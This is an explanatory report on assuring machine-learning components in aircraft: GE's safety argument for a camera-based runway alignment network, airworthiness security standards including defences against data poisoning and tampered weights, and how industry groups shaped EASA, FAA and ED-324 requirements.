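If the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline and parallel to it, θ is zero and the command depends only on the distance d. A channel that always output the correct angle and a distance of zero would meet its requirement as printed, but the aircraft would stay 8 metres off centre.

The requirements also set no limit on the error in the angle, so a tester could not say whether a network that is 5 degrees off has passed. They apply during the approach, but the network was trained on pictures taken from an aircraft on the ground. Paul and colleagues offer the requirements as examples, but a reviewer would have to conclude that this set does not possess Intent.

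### The premises

The argument covers only the filter and the network. GE assumes that engineers will certify the cameras, flight management system and autopilot separately, by existing standards or with the same three properties. For the filter and network, the premises amount to the following:

| Property | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The development data suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. The network is never used outside its intended scope. |
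| Correctness | The developers trained the network properly. A separate set of qualification data represents the foreseeable conditions. The network meets its requirements on those data, both after training and on the aircraft's computer. |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the filter and network. Requirements on them, or on the systems that receive their output, mitigate each one. |

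GE argues for innocuity by contradiction, because engineers cannot identify surplus parts of a network the way they can identify surplus lines of code. If some part of the network could have an unacceptable impact, that impact would be a failure condition. The safety assessment would therefore have identified it, and a requirement would have mitigated it. GE concludes that no such part exists.

The logic is valid, but it depends on a complete list of failure conditions. Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in the real world. Their broad definition partly helps, because "any network behaviour that can contribute to a failure higher up" covers every dangerous output, including those nobody has thought of. But engineers cannot design a specific remedy for an unknown cause, so they need a safeguard that works whatever made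 the output wrong. In GE's design, that safeguard is the comparison between channels.

The requirement on training data is a weaker safeguard because it covers only known variations, and a network may still mishandle a variation it was trained on. Paul and colleagues do not assess the quality of this requirement in their study.

### One simulated runway

GE used the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) and a network that others had already trained on it. The pictures show one runway in the X-Plane simulator, taken once a second by a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B. The dataset has 179,327 training pictures and 26,396 test pictures, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night.

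The image processing follows the method of Julian and colleagues. It crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to greyscale and divides it into 128 squares. It then averages the brightest pixels in each square and shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5. The network receives the resulting 128 values and has only 32 neurons between its inputs and its two outputs.

Five networks with different training data gave these losses on the test pictures, where lower is better:

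| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

GE's study uses the network trained on all four conditions, which does better at night than the network trained only on night pictures. Its night loss is still four to six times its daytime losses.

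The loss is a cumulative mean squared error. If "cumulative" means that the errors in the two outputs are added,

loss = average of (error in d)² + average of (error in θ)²

The sum mixes two units because d is in metres and θ is in degrees. A loss of 15.7 could come from a typical position error of 4 metres with no angle error, a typical angle error of 4 degrees with no position error, or smaller errors in both.

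An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A network that was always 1.8 metres off would have a loss of 3.2, about the same as the morning result, and so would a network that was exact on 99% of pictures and 18 metres off on the rest. The first would keep the aircraft near the centreline, but the second could steer it off the runway if several bad pictures came in a row. To turn the test results into a safety figure, engineers would have to define a dangerous error, count how often one lasts long enough to matter, and weight the conditions by how often aircraft land in them.

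A network that performs well on average can still make a dangerous sequence of errors. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulated taxi runs with a network of this size, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. They then searched for small changes to the pictures that would steer it away. When each of a picture's 128 values could change by up to 2.7% of the brightness range, they found no failure. At 2.8%, a sequence of 26 altered pictures took the aircraft more than 10 metres off centre, and at 4%, 11 were enough. Random noise would rarely produce such a sequence, but a run of skid marks or puddles might push the estimates in the same direction for several seconds.

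The data have other gaps. The training and test pictures come from the same runway, so the test results do not show how well the network would work at another airport. All the pictures come from the right wing, so there are none for training or testing the nose and left-wing channels. Julian and colleagues taxied at 5 metres per second, far slower than an aircraft that has just touched down.

### When the channels agree on a wrong answer

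Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres left of the centreline. The table shows some estimates of that distance that the three channels might produce, where a negative number places the aircraft to the right.

| Channel estimates (metres) | Alert? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | No | The aircraft steers back to the centre |
| 6, 6, 0 | No | A majority vote would choose the right value |
| 6, 0, −5 | After ten cycles | The system announces a failure |
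| 6, 0, 0 | No | A majority vote would choose the wrong value |
| 0, 0, 0 | No | The aircraft stays 6 metres off centre |

The alert detects disagreement between the three channels, so it cannot detect an error they all share. At night, all three would get worse together. If each channel were dangerously wrong in one landing in 1,000 and shared 1% of those errors with the others, they would agree on a dangerous value about once in 100,000 landings. For one-hour flights, that is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

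Designers would also have to decide how large a difference between the three networks' outputs counts as disagreement, because the outputs will almost never match exactly. The alert will sound on ordinary landings if this tolerance is too small and miss real disagreements if it is too large.

The requirement does not specify the length of a cycle either. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees off course drifts sideways by about 3 metres every second. It would drift 1.6 metres before the alert at 20 cycles a second, but 31 metres at one cycle a second, the rate at which the training pictures were taken. A drift of 31 metres would take it off a runway 45 metres wide.

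Even if the system gives a timely alert that it cannot determine its position, the aircraft has lost its lateral steering, which GE also classifies as catastrophic. The aircraft also loses this steering if glare or fog makes the input filter reject the pictures in all three channels. A pilot may be able to take over at Level 2, but at Level 3B the aircraft needs another automatic way to stay on the runway, and GE's design has none. Paul and colleagues say they chose redundancy as a simple example and that other safeguards are possible.

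### The battery monitor that came first

GE had already tried the approach on a less critical system. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) examines a backup battery that powers the flight data recorder for ten minutes if the aircraft's main supply fails. Two networks estimate the battery's charge and general health. The system recharges the battery when the charge falls to 30% and signals that maintenance is needed when the health falls to 70%. A failure would have minor effects, so the assurance level was D.

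The lower level made the argument much easier to support. GE left out the premises that the training data contain no malicious or incorrect samples and that the developers used the intended data. It reasoned that the data serve as detailed software requirements, which developers need not review at level D. Both premises would apply at level A. Reviewers could support most of the other premises by checking documents, and test results would support the rest.

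Even so, the evidence was incomplete. The charge network was trained on data from one battery, and GE tested it on three others. Daw and Holloway report that Innocuity was established for the battery's health monitor, but that Intent and Correctness could not be fully demonstrated because of doubts about how representative the data were. This is hard to reconcile with GE's own argument, in which Innocuity depends on Correctness because a requirement that mitigates a failure helps only if the product meets it.

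### What level A would still require

The 2026 study shows that engineers can trace a catastrophic hazard to conditions on a network's data, outputs and neighbouring systems, and it shows where that reasoning is incomplete. It does not show that the runway system is safe, because most of the argument's premises have no supporting evidence. Paul and colleagues ask how to define an abnormal picture, test whether data are representative, quantify a network's failure probability and detect its failures in operation.

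An applicant would first have to complete the requirements by adding limits on the errors in distance and angle, a specification for the filter, and a tolerance and cycle time for the alert. The data would have to include real pictures taken from all three camera positions at landing speeds on many runways, with some runways reserved for qualification.

The network has about a tenth as many hidden neurons as each ACAS Xu network, so formal verification could probably establish how far small changes to the 128 inputs can move its outputs. Engineers would also have to show that the aircraft stays on the runway when it acts on those outputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) simulated a similar controller from nine starting positions, and the aircraft stayed on the runway every time. The paper notes that these runs do not guarantee safety,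 because they leave out most of the paths the aircraft could take.

The applicant would need numbers as well as premises for the argument. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) proposes adding measures of confidence to structured arguments and tries this on a drone that taxis with learned sensors. For the runway system, the most important number is how often the channels agree on a dangerous value. By the 3/n rule, showing that this happens less than once in 100,000 landings would take about 300,000 independent landings without such an event.

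An independent monitor and backup, perhaps using satellite navigation or the airport's radio guidance, would then have to prevent all but one in 10,000 of those events from becoming a catastrophe:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

The backup would also have to steer the aircraft when the cameras provide no usable pictures. If it can do that reliably enough for level A, the applicant will have to explain what the neural network adds.

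## Security against tampering and deception

In its argument for the runway alignment system, GE assumes that the development data contain no malicious samples, and its requirement on training data covers only "non-adversarial" variations. Aviation handles deliberate attacks through a separate discipline called airworthiness security. According to EUROCAE's *ED-203A Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), this discipline is separate because existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption".

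### An attacker does not wait for bad luck

In the ground spoiler example, the chance that both landing gear sensors fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. That figure is irrelevant if an attacker can write to the network that carries both signals, because the attacker can falsify both at once and can wait until the pilot has armed the spoilers for landing.

Failure rates averaged over flight hours don't account for attacks. A broken sensor affects one aircraft, but an attack that works on one aircraft will probably work on every other aircraft with the same software. A trained model's response to a rare input normally matters only as often as the aircraft meets that input, but an attacker can search for the input and supply it.

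Security engineers have no accident statistics to work from, so they estimate how difficult an attack would be, considering the access, knowledge and equipment it would take. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by the US Government Accountability Office, said there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. This is weak evidence about the future, because aircraft are gaining connections to outside networks and attackers can change their methods.

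### The DO-326 / ED-202 process

DO-326, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-202, sets out how to assess and reduce security risks during certification. DO-356 / ED-203 provides the methods, and DO-355 / ED-204 explains how to keep the protections working after delivery.

The process deals with "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) defines this as human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access or changes to its information or interfaces. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks and radio jamming. The airworthiness rules also exclude attacks that cannot affect safety, such as the theft of card numbers from a cabin payment terminal, which other laws cover. The FAA lists maintenance laptops, USB devices, software loaded at the airport, satellite links and GPS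 data among the possible entry points.

In outline, the assessment in EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020) goes like this:

1. Engineers describe the security environment, including what they assume about airlines and other outside organisations.
2. They list the assets an attacker might target, such as software, data and connections.
3. They trace the paths by which an attacker could reach each asset.
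4. They work out what a successful attack would do to the aircraft. The result is a threat condition, the security counterpart of a failure condition, and it uses the same severity classes.
5. They judge how difficult the attack would be with the existing protections in place.
6. They combine severity and difficulty into a risk. If the risk is unacceptable, they add protection, check that it works, and assess the risk again.

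The last step has no equivalent of the 10⁻⁹ limit. EASA says acceptability depends on the product, so a threat condition with a major effect might be acceptable on a large helicopter but not on a large aeroplane.

Protective measures also need assurance, because faulty ones may not stop an attack. Engineers can give each measure a security assurance level, which works much like a design assurance level and requires more careful development where an attack would have worse effects. EASA expects engineers to verify the measures through analysis, reviews and robustness testing, and where necessary by trying to break in as an attacker would.

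### Which rules and editions apply

EASA has had a security specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, since 2020. According to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024), the specification requires equipment suppliers as well as aircraft manufacturers to identify, assess and mitigate security risks.

The FAA has used special conditions for the same purpose since the Boeing 787, and issued 68 sets from 2013 to 2022. In August 2024, it proposed a permanent rule, section 25.1319, with matching rules for engines and propellers. In June 2025, an FAA official expected the rule to be published in January 2026, according to minutes from RTCA (2025), but the FAA missed that date. On 1 June 2026, it published another set of special conditions, for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200. ARSA (2026), a trade association for repair stations, reported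 that the modification opens previously isolated electronics to outside networks. The same day, Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted that the FAA had not sent the final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July, GAO still described the rule as a proposal.

The delay makes little practical difference to an applicant with a large aeroplane, because the special conditions already impose essentially the same requirements. It mainly adds paperwork, as the FAA spends about 170 hours on each set of special conditions.

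| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-326B / ED-202B | Security process for certification | ED-202B published October 2024 |
| DO-356A / ED-203A | Methods | ED-203A published June 2018, revision B planned |
| DO-355A / ED-204A | Security in service | DO-355A published September 2020, revision B in preparation |
| CS 25.1319 | EASA specification for large aeroplanes | In force since 2020 |
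| Section 25.1319 | FAA rule for large aeroplanes | Proposed August 2024, not final in July 2026 |
| Part-IS | EU rules for organisations | In force |

An authority may still recognise an older edition of a security standard after a new one is published. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (ED-202B, 2024) replaced ED-202A and added a questionnaire on how a design change affects security, which would help developers who regularly retrain a model. But in August 2026, EASA's online rules still contained a version of *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) that named ED-202A, though EASA is revising AMC 20-42. EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026) answers manufacturers' questions about ED-202B and ED-203A without changing the compliance requirements.

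Part-IS regulates organisations, not aircraft. Regulation 2022/1645, which has applied since 16 October 2025, covers airports and the companies that design and produce aircraft. Regulation 2023/203, which has applied since 22 February 2026, covers airlines, maintenance organisations and training organisations, among others. EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* proposed ways to comply with both regulations. Organisations must run an information security management system, which EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) describes as a systematic way to establish, monitor and keep improving their information security.

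Part-IS matters for machine learning because much of a model's development happens on company computers, long before there is anything to install on an aircraft. An approved manufacturer must protect those computers if tampering could affect aviation safety. A labelling contractor may hold no aviation approval, so the manufacturer would have to impose the protections by contract. The FAA has no equivalent of Part-IS, although one of its officials said at the June 2025 meeting that it would probably produce one.

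### Threats from the first picture to the last flight

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) identifies a model's training data and development environment as vulnerable, and threats to the model continue after delivery.

| Stage | Threat | Protection | Limit of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Somebody inserts false pictures or changes labels | Known sources, restricted access, independent label checks | Sampling can miss a few altered pictures |
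| Training | A software library or pretrained model contains hidden behaviour | Fixed versions from vetted suppliers, an isolated training computer | Nobody can find the behaviour by reading the weights |
| Loading on to the aircraft | Somebody alters the weights | Digital signatures | The signature will also be valid on a model trained on poisoned data |
| Flight | Somebody creates a deceptive scene or radio signal | Comparison with an independent source | An attacker may deceive both sources |
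| Any time after release | Somebody steals the model | Encryption, restricted access | Equipment stays in service for decades and changes hands |

Data poisoning is hard to detect because an attacker needs to alter only a few examples. The runway dataset of Bougacha and colleagues contains about 110,000 pictures. If an attacker changed the labels on 100 of them, all showing one unusual marking beside the runway, a reviewer who checked 500 pictures at random would have a 63% chance of seeing none of the altered ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would need to check about 3,250, and might then dismiss the wrong label as an ordinary mistake.

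Testing may not reveal the problem either. If the marking appears in none of the test pictures, the poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. If the attacker altered a source that supplies both the training and the test labels, the model's wrong answers will be counted as correct. Some ordinary quality checks also help against poisoning. The overhead views that Bougacha and colleagues used to correct their runway corners would probably also have exposed a deliberately shifted corner.

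An attacker who compromises a library or pretrained model gains similar influence without access to the pictures. Developers can avoid the risk of a pretrained model by training from random weights, but they need more data and still depend on somebody else's training software. If they record the exact version of every library, they can at least find out which models are affected when somebody discovers a problem.

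The main protection against altered weights is a digital signature. The developer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key. A computer on the aircraft recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one weight, the check fails.

Airlines cannot yet rely on file signatures everywhere. According to RTCA's minutes, manufacturers are only beginning to sign their files. The minutes also record a request for a universal tool to verify signatures. Some older equipment is too limited to verify them itself, so the check has to happen before loading, and someone could still alter the file after the check but before it reaches the aircraft. Committee members also complained that the current documents do not cover databases adequately. A file of model weights stored separately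 from the code, like the helicopter weight estimator's, is arguably more like a database than a program.

National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that in February the FAA ordered physical locking features for network interfaces on certain Bombardier aeroplanes to keep out unauthorised users.

Theft of a model can endanger aircraft indirectly, because the attacker can then take time to search, undetected, for inputs that the model mishandles. Designers would therefore be unwise to rely on keeping a model secret. The Aerospace Industries Association also warns of attacks that bypass a model instead of fooling it. For example, an attacker might dazzle a camera so that the input monitor disconnects a landing aid that was working correctly.

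### How far deceptive inputs carry over to a moving aircraft

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find by searching for them. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer simulated 400 ordinary taxi runs without a failure, which by the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.75% per run with 95% confidence. Yet their search found sequences of slightly altered images that steered the same aircraft far off the centreline.

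The result is a threshold, a change of about 2.8% of the brightness range, rather than a success rate. It also depends on a great deal of control over the pictures, because the search directly changed the 128 numbers that enter the network and chose new changes for each picture. An attacker who could do that on a real aircraft would already control the data between the camera and the network, and would have no reason to limit the changes to 2.8%.

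An attacker outside the aircraft has to change the scene. A mark on the tarmac moves through the picture as the aircraft approaches, so the attacker can't use it to produce any sequence of images they want. The mark also has to work in changing light and from positions the attacker can't control exactly. However, a large bright shape could change parts of the picture by far more than 2.8%. Researchers therefore can't tell from the simulation how often an attack on a real taxiway would succeed. To find out, they would have to place patterns on one and taxi past them repeatedly, at different speeds and times of day.

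Katz and colleagues found a similar weakness in collision avoidance, where small input changes could sometimes alter an ACAS Xu network's advice. An attacker might try to cause such a change with false radio signals. GAO's second *Aviation Cybersecurity* report (September 2026) found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks. The report also warns that someone could send pilots fraudulent messages cancelling their clearances, because the text messaging applications have weak authentication.

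An attacker who can imitate an aircraft convincingly does not need to exploit a flaw in the network. The original ACAS Xu table would also advise a turn away from the fake aircraft. Making the network more robust would not help, because its output would be correct for the information it received. The system has to check that information, for example by comparing a reported position with a separate measurement.

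### From threat to requirement for a landing aid

In a hypothetical example, a camera system finds the runway and guides the pilot towards it. The crew also have radio landing guidance, so safety engineers class misleading camera guidance as a major failure condition and assign level C. The developer retrains the model twice a year, and airline staff load the new weights from a maintenance laptop.

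The security engineers consider what would happen if somebody altered the weights file so that the system guided aircraft at one airport towards a taxiway 180 metres to the left of the runway. The system could still work perfectly everywhere else, so a test flight at another airport would not reveal the tampering.

They first check the severity. The "major" classification assumes that the crew will notice a difference between the camera and the radio guidance. If the laptop can also change which radio guidance the aircraft selects or how it is displayed, the same attacker could make the two agree, and the threat condition would be more severe than the failure condition. The FAA's proposed rule has applicants consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems" for this reason.

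Next they consider the difficulty. If the camera computer accepts any file in the right format, the attacker needs access to one laptop and some knowledge of machine learning. The engineers decide that this is too easy for a major effect, and write these requirements:

- The camera computer shall reject a weights file unless it carries a valid signature from the developer.
- It shall reject any version older than the installed one unless the developer has authorised the return. Otherwise, an attacker could reload a genuine old model with a known weakness.
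- The credentials for loading weights shall not permit changes to the radio guidance or the display.

Testers try to load a file with one weight changed after signing, a file signed with the wrong key, and an old genuine file. The computer should reject all three. A separate team then tries to get an altered model onto the aircraft by any route it can find.

The developer must also tell airlines how to protect the laptop and what to do when the computer rejects a file. According to GAO, US airlines use such guidance to write network security programmes for their aircraft, and the FAA oversees these programmes. But at the June 2025 committee meeting, a participant said that security guidance Honeywell sends to aircraft manufacturers does not reach the airlines, and Boeing said that many assumptions about operators had never been validated. This is a good reason to put the signature check in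 the camera computer, where it works even if the airline has never read the guidance.

None of these requirements protects against someone making the taxiway look like the runway, perhaps with lights. From three nautical miles away, the taxiway is about 2 degrees to the side of the runway, within the 4 degrees that Cappi and colleagues allowed. A geometric check on the corners might also miss the deception, because the false runway could have a plausible shape. A satellite receiver would reveal the 180-metre error, so the engineers could require the system to withdraw its guidance when its position differs from the receiver's by more than, say, 50 metres.

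The DO-326 process probably would not lead anyone to write that requirement, because the lights are a physical deception that involves no unauthorised access to the aircraft's electronics. Designers of camera systems should therefore cover deceptive scenes in the safety assessment if the security assessment leaves them out.

### A first issue without security

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association urged the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee to include security in the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324. It argued that existing standards help secure onboard software but do not protect against data poisoning. It warned that without guidance, applicants might be unable to show compliance, and authorities could not then approve their systems.

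The committee left security out of scope, according to August 2025 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, which give no reason. The slides also report that the EUROCAE side approved a security subgroup, number 9, in July. At that point, the subgroup was still working on its charter and planned to analyse the gaps in existing guidance. The companion report on security is due at the end of December 2026, almost three years after the association's request.

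There are reasonable arguments for publishing without it. Aviation already covers software assurance and security in separate documents, and developers of conventional software use DO-178C alongside DO-326. The limit to level C reduces the harm an attack on the model alone can do. The draft was also running late, and a new chapter on a fast-changing subject would probably have delayed it further.

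These arguments work well for the installed model, because the landing aid's signature requirements would be much the same for any other software. They are weaker for the training data, because developers working under DO-178C have nothing comparable to the 110,000 examples that act as requirements here. ARP6983 / ED-324 is the standard for collecting, labelling and checking such data. Part-IS covers the computers that hold the data, at least in the EU, but does not explain how to find poisoned pictures. The gap may be wider for air traffic systems, which the new standard also covers, because the association found no security standard for ground software equivalent to the one for aircraft.

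The association was therefore right about the data, but it overstated the effect on approvals, because an applicant may propose its own means of compliance. Developers already have to trace where their data came from, so the committee could have included a few basic protections without adding much work, such as fingerprints for approved datasets and a second label check by somebody without access to the originals. Until the subgroup's guidance appears, each applicant will have to agree on such measures with the authority. EASA already suggests that regulators ask how an applicant protected its datasets and how it will detect cyber threats once the system is in service.

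## How industry research groups shape the requirements

The leaders of the committee writing ARP6983 / ED-324 come mostly from companies that will have to follow the standard. Companies also study assurance methods jointly with regulators, pool research in consortia, and lobby. Regulators want companies' help because companies have the flight data, the prototypes and many of the engineers who have built machine learning for aircraft. But a company also saves money if the requirements are light or match how it already works.

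### Who writes the standard

The committee consists of EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34, and has drawn more than 500 engineers since 2019. EUROCAE lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as the chairs of WG-114. The secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, works for the equipment maker Simmonds Precision, and the document editor, David Redman, works for the research cooperative AVSI. Kaakai was also first author on the 2022 paper that set out the development process at the core of the standard.

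Separate subgroups work on applications, the development process, implementation, system safety, human factors and security, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). SAE puts the draft to a vote of its committee members, who can attach comments. EUROCAE invites comments from anyone, including non-members who register. Once the working group has dealt with the comments, EUROCAE's Council decides whether to publish. A general assembly elects the Council's 8 to 20 members each year from candidates that the full member organisations nominate. EUROCAE had 350 full members in 2025, so one company could not get a standard published on its own.

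Airbus staff also chair or co-chair EUROCAE's groups on aircraft safety assessment, electronic hardware and security. Developers will have to use these groups' standards alongside ED-324. (An engineer from the defence company Helsing chairs the group on airborne software.) Having Airbus staff lead several groups probably helps keep the standards consistent, and it gives Airbus early knowledge of what each will require. A chair can steer the discussion but cannot impose a text, because the committee works by consensus.

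EASA and FAA specialists take part in the discussions, and their agencies later decide whether to recognise the resulting standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will recognise it only if it covers air traffic systems, keeps its full technical scope, and reflects practices from a wide range of companies and use cases. The last condition makes it harder for one company to write its own methods into the standard. The agencies have bargaining power because a standard that neither recognised would be of little use to the companies that have spent seven years on it.

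### From a start-up's project to a draft rule

The W-shaped development process is the easiest idea to trace to industry research. In July 2019, EASA and Daedalean, then a start-up working on camera-based landing, began a ten-month project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). They worked under an innovation partnership contract, which EASA uses to study new technology with a company. Their first report, in March 2020, introduced the W-shaped process, which EASA said at the time would be key to enabling the certification of machine learning.

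*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Seven of its authors worked for Daedalean and six for EASA, including Guillaume Soudain, whom EASA (2025) lists as its programme manager for AI. EASA was writing its first guidance for Level 1 systems at the same time, and each team used the other's work.

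| Date | Document | What happened to the W |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | First CoDANN report | EASA and Daedalean define it, using a landing system as the example |
| April 2021 | EASA's draft Level 1 guidance | EASA adopts it and renames two of the steps |
| May 2021 | Second CoDANN report | The team takes over the new names and works through the remaining steps |
| March 2024 | EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 | EASA extends the guidance to Level 2 and includes the landing system as a worked example |
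| Summer 2025 | Consultation draft of ED-324 | The committee sets out a similar path with two Vs |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | EASA refers to the draft standard in its first proposal |

The early links between industry research and EASA's guidance are well documented. Cima and colleagues write that EASA based its Level 1 guidance on both CoDANN projects, other work with industry, and its own internal work. Daedalean likewise says only that the reports "partly led" to the guidance. The names of the steps also show a connection. EASA changed "data verification" to "independent data and learning verification", and the second CoDANN report adopted the new name.

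The link to the standard is less certain. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the committee's W-shaped process "similar" to EASA's but do not say which was based on the other. The committee was already at work during the first CoDANN project, whose report surveyed the committee's efforts, so ideas may have moved in both directions. The committee also considered outside work, including a French white paper on certification and a US standard for self-driving vehicles.

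EASA based its rulemaking on Concept Paper Issue 2, which already contained the W-shaped process, and then referred in its proposal to a draft standard with a similar one. The agreement between these documents is weak evidence that the process works, because their writers were reading one another's work.

Daedalean had a commercial interest in the outcome because it wanted to sell the kind of system that the process was meant to make certifiable. The contract did not promise it an approval, and the second report includes a disclaimer saying so. But Daedalean kept the copyright, and EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) states that one appendix stayed confidential until Daedalean released it in January 2024. The appendix analyses whether graphics processors can meet EASA's hardware guidance, a problem for anyone who wants to run a large network on an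 aircraft. Other companies waited more than two and a half years for this analysis, although it came from a regulator's own project.

### Other research with regulators

The FAA also tried the W-shaped process with Daedalean. In March 2021, FAA staff were on board in Florida for two test flights and 18 approaches with the company's landing system. According to *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release published by AVweb, one aim was to test whether the process could satisfy the FAA's intent for future certification policy. Avidyne, which was developing products with Daedalean, supplied the aircraft. In *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*, Aviation Week expected the research to help shape the requirements.

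The FAA does not appear to have adopted the process, and it has criticised the draft standard, which contains a similar process. Joint research let Daedalean present its views to both agencies, but only EASA based its guidance on the result.

The FAA sponsored GE's runway alignment study, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The study may influence requirements through its choice of problem. Paul and colleagues chose the runway system from four candidates, and "FAA Commercial Interest" was one of the criteria with the highest weight. Choices like this determine which systems have published safety arguments when someone later writes a requirement.

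Companies' projects also supply the examples in official guidance. In Concept Paper Issue 2, EASA devotes about 14 pages to Daedalean's landing system and includes an automatic taxiing system from a joint contract with Boeing. EASA studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace under the same kind of contract, in the ForMuLA project. Applicants whose products resemble these examples can follow a worked example, while others have to interpret the general text.

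The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded MLEAP, with a budget that EASA gives as €1.475 million. EASA managed the contract and names three consortium members: Airbus Protect, which belongs to the Airbus group; LNE, the French national metrology laboratory; and Numalis, a software company. Their task was to find practical means of compliance for learning assurance. EASA describes the development pipeline they recommended as a practical implementation of its own W-shaped process, so the consortium was refining that process more than testing it against an alternative.

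Airbus still has a conflict of interest despite the public funding, because it will be an applicant. But the results, such as the inconclusive generalisation bounds for deep networks, did not favour applicants.

The FAA also consulted companies while it wrote its roadmap. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, dates the work to a 2022 recommendation from the agency's research advisory committee. The FAA held discussions with industry in October 2023 and March 2024, between rounds of internal review. Pham says EASA's work, and the industry feedback and experience that followed it, helped inform the roadmap. This account documents industry's influence but not its extent, because Pham does not list what the companies asked for or what the FAA changed.

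### Consortia and the people who move between them

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) at Texas A&M University organises joint research on problems that its member companies share, even when they compete for orders. It calls each project an "authorization for expenditure" (AFE), and the project on machine learning was AFE 87.

Redman and colleagues list 47 participants, 35 of them from eight companies: Airbus, Boeing, Collins, Embraer, GE, Honeywell, Saab and Thales. Honeywell had the largest group, with nine people. Another seven participants came from the FAA, three from AVSI and two from NASA. Regulators were present but heavily outnumbered when the industry first worked out in detail why the existing standards were insufficient.

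The people involved in the project provide clearer evidence of its influence on the standards committee than its text does. Members of its management committee promoted the creation of the SAE and EUROCAE groups and said they would bring the project's recommendations to them. Redman became the standard's editor, and Zakrzewski, who took part in AFE 87 for Collins, became WG-114's secretary. The project also suggested applying the Overarching Properties to machine learning. GE later did so with FAA funding, and Michael Durling of GE worked on both projects.

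Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence. AFE 87 advised against systems that keep learning in service, and EASA, the FAA and the draft standard all exclude such systems for now. The regulators may have followed this advice, but they could easily have reached the same conclusion independently. AVSI has since started a follow-on project, AFE 89, to develop practical approaches to assurance.

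France has two comparable programmes. One is DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project of IRT Saint Exupéry, a publicly and industrially funded research institute in Toulouse. DEEL's certification workgroup wrote the 2021 white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* for aviation, railways and carmaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the paper among the works that the standards committee considered, so its influence is documented, at least in general terms. Cima and colleagues describe its findings as compatible with CoDANN's.

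Confiance.ai was larger and less specific to aviation. It began in 2021 with a budget of about €45 million over four years, and brought Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and other companies together with public research institutes. They developed methods and software tools for building trustworthy AI into industrial products. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention the programme among the sources for the draft standard. It may still have had some influence through Airbus and Thales, which now supply WG-114's chairs, but this is an inference from their membership in both groups.

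### What company laboratories choose to study

Collins Aerospace has focused on networks small enough to analyse, such as the bearing estimator and the cruise-level adviser, and on monitors for networks that are too large. It chose the adviser as a low-risk trial for the FAA's issue paper process.

The FAA may have learned from that project which six characteristics to ask for, or Collins may have chosen a function it expected would satisfy the agency. Either way, requirements that suit a few numerical inputs have not been tested much.

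Airbus Helicopters has researched how to move a trained model to an aircraft computer without changing its results. The draft standard also requires that the model keep its performance after the move. Louis Fabre of Airbus Helicopters co-wrote both this research and the paper with Bezzecchi, which urges the FAA and EASA to endorse the standard once it appears. The research shows that a small network can meet the requirement. It is harder to say whether the research also helped shape the requirement, because EASA's guidance already contained a similar one.

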